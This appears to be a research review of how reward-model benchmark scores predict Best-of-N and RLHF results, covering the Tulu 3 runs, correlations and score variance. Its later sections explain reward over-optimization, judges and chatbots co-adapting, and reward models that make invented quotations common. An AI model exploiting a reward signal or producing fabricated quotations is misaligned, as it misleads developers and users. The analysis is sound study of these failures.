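Developers use judges mainly to pick the best of several responses (Best-of-N) and to train models (RLHF). A judge's benchmark score predicts its results in Best-of-N much better than its results in RLHF.

### Picking the best of several text responses

Malik and colleagues tested Best-of-N with 113 reward models. An early 8-billion-parameter version of the Tulu 3 chatbot wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests. Two of the tests cover mathematics, and the others cover coding, factual recall, general reasoning, following instructions and open-ended chat. For each reward model, the researchers graded only the response to each prompt that the model scored highest.

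The researchers compared each reward model's average result on the seven tests with its RewardBench 2 score. The correlation was 0.87, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means no linear relationship. The factuality domain was the best predictor. The mathematics domain was particularly good at predicting results in mathematics and coding, so a developer with a narrow purpose may learn more from one domain score than from the average. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the seven tests not measuring those skills directly.

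A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. One reward model scored 67.1% on RewardBench 2 and averaged 50.0 in Best-of-N, while another scored 60.0% but averaged 53.6.

The researchers also chose a setting where the judge matters. They tried stronger chatbots first, but too many of the 16 responses were correct. When 15 of 16 are correct, a random choice succeeds 94% of the time, so a perfect judge can add only six percentage points, compared with 75 when four are correct. The choice of judge will probably matter less on tests like these for developers who already have a strong model.

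### Picking the best image or answer about an image

The multimodal benchmarks report similar correlations from far fewer judges.

| Benchmark | Judges | Candidates per prompt | Results compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | 16 | Average of seven text tests | 0.87 |
| VL-RewardBench | 6 | 8 | MMMU-Pro, separately for two models | 0.95 and 0.91 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 7 | 8 | One test for each of four tasks, separately for two models | Above 0.8 in all eight cases |

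With so few judges, a high correlation can be partly luck. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.95 from six judges is compatible with a true value from about 0.58 to 0.99, and a correlation of 0.8 from seven judges with one from 0.12 to 0.97. The range for RewardBench 2, which used 113 reward models, is only 0.82 to 0.91, though it should be somewhat wider because many of those models share a starting model or training data. Eight high correlations are more convincing than one, but less convincing than they would be if the same seven judges hadn't produced them all.

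The improvements were large. In the VL-RewardBench experiment by Li and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge raised a small LLaVA model's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. Hu and colleagues ran knockout tournaments, in which the judge compares two candidate outputs at a time and the winner advances. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on a visual reasoning test rose from 32% to 45%, and the image generator FLUX's score on a test of following prompts rose from 73% to 79%.

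Some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro, so the benchmark overlaps with the test whose results it is used to predict. Hu and colleagues avoided this overlap for illustrated text by removing the pairs that came from the test they were predicting scores on.

A strong model can often solve the question itself and pick the candidate that matches its own answer, so it will do well both on the benchmark and in Best-of-N. A correlation between the two therefore doesn't show whether the benchmark predicts Best-of-N results any better than a general ranking of the models by ability, which a developer could look up for free.

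### The 17 RLHF runs

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their own reward models to train the same early Tulu chatbot by RLHF with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the model can change in each step. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. A version that developers had trained with DPO, on preference data that also went into many of the reward models, averaged 60.3.

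In the table, "matched" means the reward model started from a Tulu model and its training data included the kind of prompts used for RLHF. The Best-of-N and RLHF averages come from different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8–68.5% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
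| Started from Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Started from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine matched reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 span almost 19 points, but the scores of the chatbots trained with them span only 1.2. The best chatbot was trained with the reward model that scored second lowest, at 55.5%. Two reward models with the same listed training settings produced chatbots that scored 59.5 and 60.3, so most of the differences within this group could be due to chance. The benchmark did identify the reward models trained on reversed labels, but above roughly 50%, higher benchmark scores did not visibly improve the chatbots.

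The three reward models based on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best Best-of-N results of all 17. Yet one of them improved the chatbot by only 0.4 points, while a reward model trained on reversed labels improved it by 2.3.

The training data doesn't explain this. One of the Llama-based reward models used the same preference data and settings as two Tulu-based ones:

| Starting model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After RLHF |
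|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 60.0% | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | 58.9% | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | 69.5% | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the chatbot it trains. The match apparently has to be close, because Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct are built on the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Why the match matters is unclear. The Best-of-N candidates came from the same chatbot that RLHF started from, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently rank its responses well, at least on the test prompts. The researchers repeated the RLHF runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the gap remained.

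The effect of mismatched prompts is less certain. With the same starting model and settings, a reward model trained only on Skywork's data led to a result of 58.5, while two runs with Tulu's data gave 59.5 and 60.3. The 1.0-point gap between the Skywork result and the lower Tulu result is not much larger than the 0.8-point gap between the two Tulu runs.

These results all come from one small chatbot and one training algorithm. The researchers also left out reward models that split text into tokens differently from Tulu, because these are harder to use in RLHF. This excluded all Qwen-based reward models.

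### How the choice of reward models changes the correlation

The 17 published results are enough to recalculate the correlations for different groups.

| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 and Best-of-N | RewardBench 2 and RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 14, without those trained on reversed labels | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| The nine matched ones | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Including the three deliberately bad reward models turns a strong negative correlation with RLHF results into a strong positive one. The correlation is negative without them because the mismatched reward models happen to have some of the highest scores, not because a better score does harm. Among the nine matched models, the relationship is too weak to distinguish from zero. Nobody choosing a reward model in practice would consider one trained on reversed labels, so the first row is the least relevant to that choice.

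The original RewardBench has the same problem. All five mismatched reward models scored higher on it than all nine matched ones, but all five produced worse chatbots.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe (its data and training method) to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This fits their results, although the benefit of a better recipe was also hard to see among the matched runs.

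### Other comparisons with RLHF

A benchmark's value also depends on what counts as a good result. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human preference as the standard for judging their benchmark. They ran RLHF with different reward models and had people compare the resulting chatbots on a public voting platform. They then looked for which benchmark measurements, out of 12 metrics across 12 domains, best predicted the votes. This work produced PPE, which has a correctness half and a human-preference half.

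Among the 14 properly trained reward models in Malik and colleagues' runs, PPE's correctness score has a correlation of −0.72 with the RLHF results, and its human-preference score has a correlation of −0.29. This is compatible with Frick and colleagues' findings, because the nine tests used by Malik and colleagues measure skills such as mathematics and coding, and a chatbot can become more pleasant to use without scoring higher on them. But a benchmark validated against votes may not predict test results, so a developer should check whether a reported correlation is with votes or with test results.

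*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) had already found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The plateau among the matched Tulu runs is a milder version of the same finding, since reward models with different accuracies led to similar results.

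### Why correct rankings can still train slowly

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, but RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between their scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025), cited by Malik and colleagues, argues that the variance of the scores matters as well as their accuracy. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response a chatbot writes to a prompt, the chatbot has little to learn from, even when the ranking is perfect.

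The reason is in the training step. In the simplest form of RLHF, the push towards a response is:

push = probability of the response × (its score − the average score of the chatbot's responses)

Suppose a chatbot gives a correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. The table shows how strongly three invented reward models would push it towards the correct answer.

| Reward model | Score if correct | Score if wrong | Accuracy | Average push |
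|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.25 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| C | 1.00, but 0.00 on a tenth of prompts | 0.00, but 1.00 on the same tenth | 90% | 0.20 |

Reward model C makes mistakes and B makes none, but C initially pushes the chatbot towards correct answers 80 times as hard. A chatbot trained with B may eventually learn to give correct answers. However, training runs have a limited budget, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model can easily outweigh score differences as small as B's.

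If all of B's gaps are equally small, a developer can simply multiply its scores by 100. That doesn't help when the gaps are large on some prompts and tiny on others. GRPO, a training algorithm described in a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, deals with each prompt separately. It samples a group of responses and rescales their scores:

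advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

After rescaling, A and B both give an advantage of +1 to the correct response and −1 to the wrong one. But if two responses are equally good and B scores them 0.51 and 0.50 by chance, they also get +1 and −1. Rescaling therefore speeds up learning from both small real differences and noise.

The variance depends on the chatbot as well as the reward model. If the chatbot finds the correct answer only 1% of the time, the variance of reward model A's scores falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses, usually from many different models, can't measure the variance for a particular chatbot. Developers can measure it by sampling several responses per prompt from their own chatbot and looking at the spread of scores.

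### Over-optimization

A reward model that is accurate at the start of training can also become less accurate as the chatbot changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known experiment on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against each one, and tracked both the smaller model's score and the gold-standard score.

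The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers measured how far the language model had drifted by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed:

Best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

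RLHF: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Best-of-N with N candidates has a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, so it drifts slowly. With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score changes as follows:

| Candidates | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Here, 16 candidates are well short of the peak. RLHF can move a model much further from its starting point, towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data or in a benchmark. This is likely one reason benchmark scores predict Best-of-N results better than RLHF results, although the Tulu runs didn't test this explanation.

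In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score. Penalizing drift had much the same effect as stopping earlier, so it didn't give a better gold score for the same amount of drift. The main limitation is that the gold scores came from another reward model with a similar design. People's judgments may differ from a reward model's scores in ways that another reward model's scores do not.

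Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each RLHF run, which hides any decline after the peak. Two reward models could look equally good even if one led to a collapse soon afterwards. A developer with reliable tests can also stop at the best checkpoint, but it is harder to know when to stop for qualities such as tone, where the reward model may be the only measure available.

The problem persists in newer systems. In their survey, Yang and colleagues warn that learned scores are still a stand-in for what the developer wants, and that they become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence. If the judge is updated along with the chatbot, the two can adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard stays flat or declines. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the feedback separately from the trained model.

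### How selection finds rare faults

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's responses contain an invented quotation, and a judge always prefers a response with one to a response without, but is otherwise perfect. When the judge compares two random responses from this chatbot, exactly one contains an invented quotation 9.5% of the time. The judge is wrong only in those cases, so its pairwise accuracy is 90.5%, which would be an excellent score on most benchmarks.

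In Best-of-N, the judge picks a response with an invented quotation whenever at least one candidate has one. The probability of this is:

1 − 0.95^N

| Candidates | Chosen response has the fault, if 5% of responses do | If 1% of responses do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 19% | 4% |
| 16 | 56% | 15% |
| 64 | 96% | 47% |

With 16 candidates, the user sees an invented quotation more than half the time, and generating more candidates raises that rate. A judge that only slightly overrates responses with invented quotations would choose them less often, because a much better response without one could still score higher.

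In RLHF, a reward model that overrates a fault even slightly can make that fault common. The language model that best meets the usual training goal multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty strength. Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05. If an invented quotation adds 0.2 to a response's score and nothing else differs, the odds of producing one rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55. A fault that appeared in 5% of responses would then appear in 74%. Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

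An accuracy benchmark may miss a judge's preference for invented quotations, because its rejected responses may not contain any. Reading the responses that the judge selects is a better check. A reviewer who reads 20 random responses from the chatbot has a 36% chance of seeing no invented quotations, but that chance is practically zero if the judge chose each of the 20 from 16 candidates.

### Tracing a trained model's faults to its reward model

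In the clearest recent example, Ban and colleagues trained an image generator on HPSv3's scores alone, and it became less faithful to its prompts as those scores rose. Training the same generator on a checklist instead made it more faithful, so the reward is a much more likely cause than an existing weakness in the generator. This is also over-optimization of a reward model in current use. HPSv3 ranked highest among the specialised text-to-image judges on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but that ranking did not predict the loss of faithfulness.

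The evidence on unfaithful summaries is more indirect. Zahraei and colleagues found that Tulu 3's reward model was less reliable on some topics, and that removing safety data from training made a chatbot more faithful on those topics. But they measured that improvement after DPO, which uses no separate reward model, so the reward model and the chatbot may have picked up the same fault separately from similar data.

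Researchers could separate these explanations by correcting the reward model's fault, retraining the chatbot from the same starting point and checking whether the chatbot's fault disappears. They would need several runs of each version, because two apparently identical settings in the Tulu experiments gave results almost a point apart.
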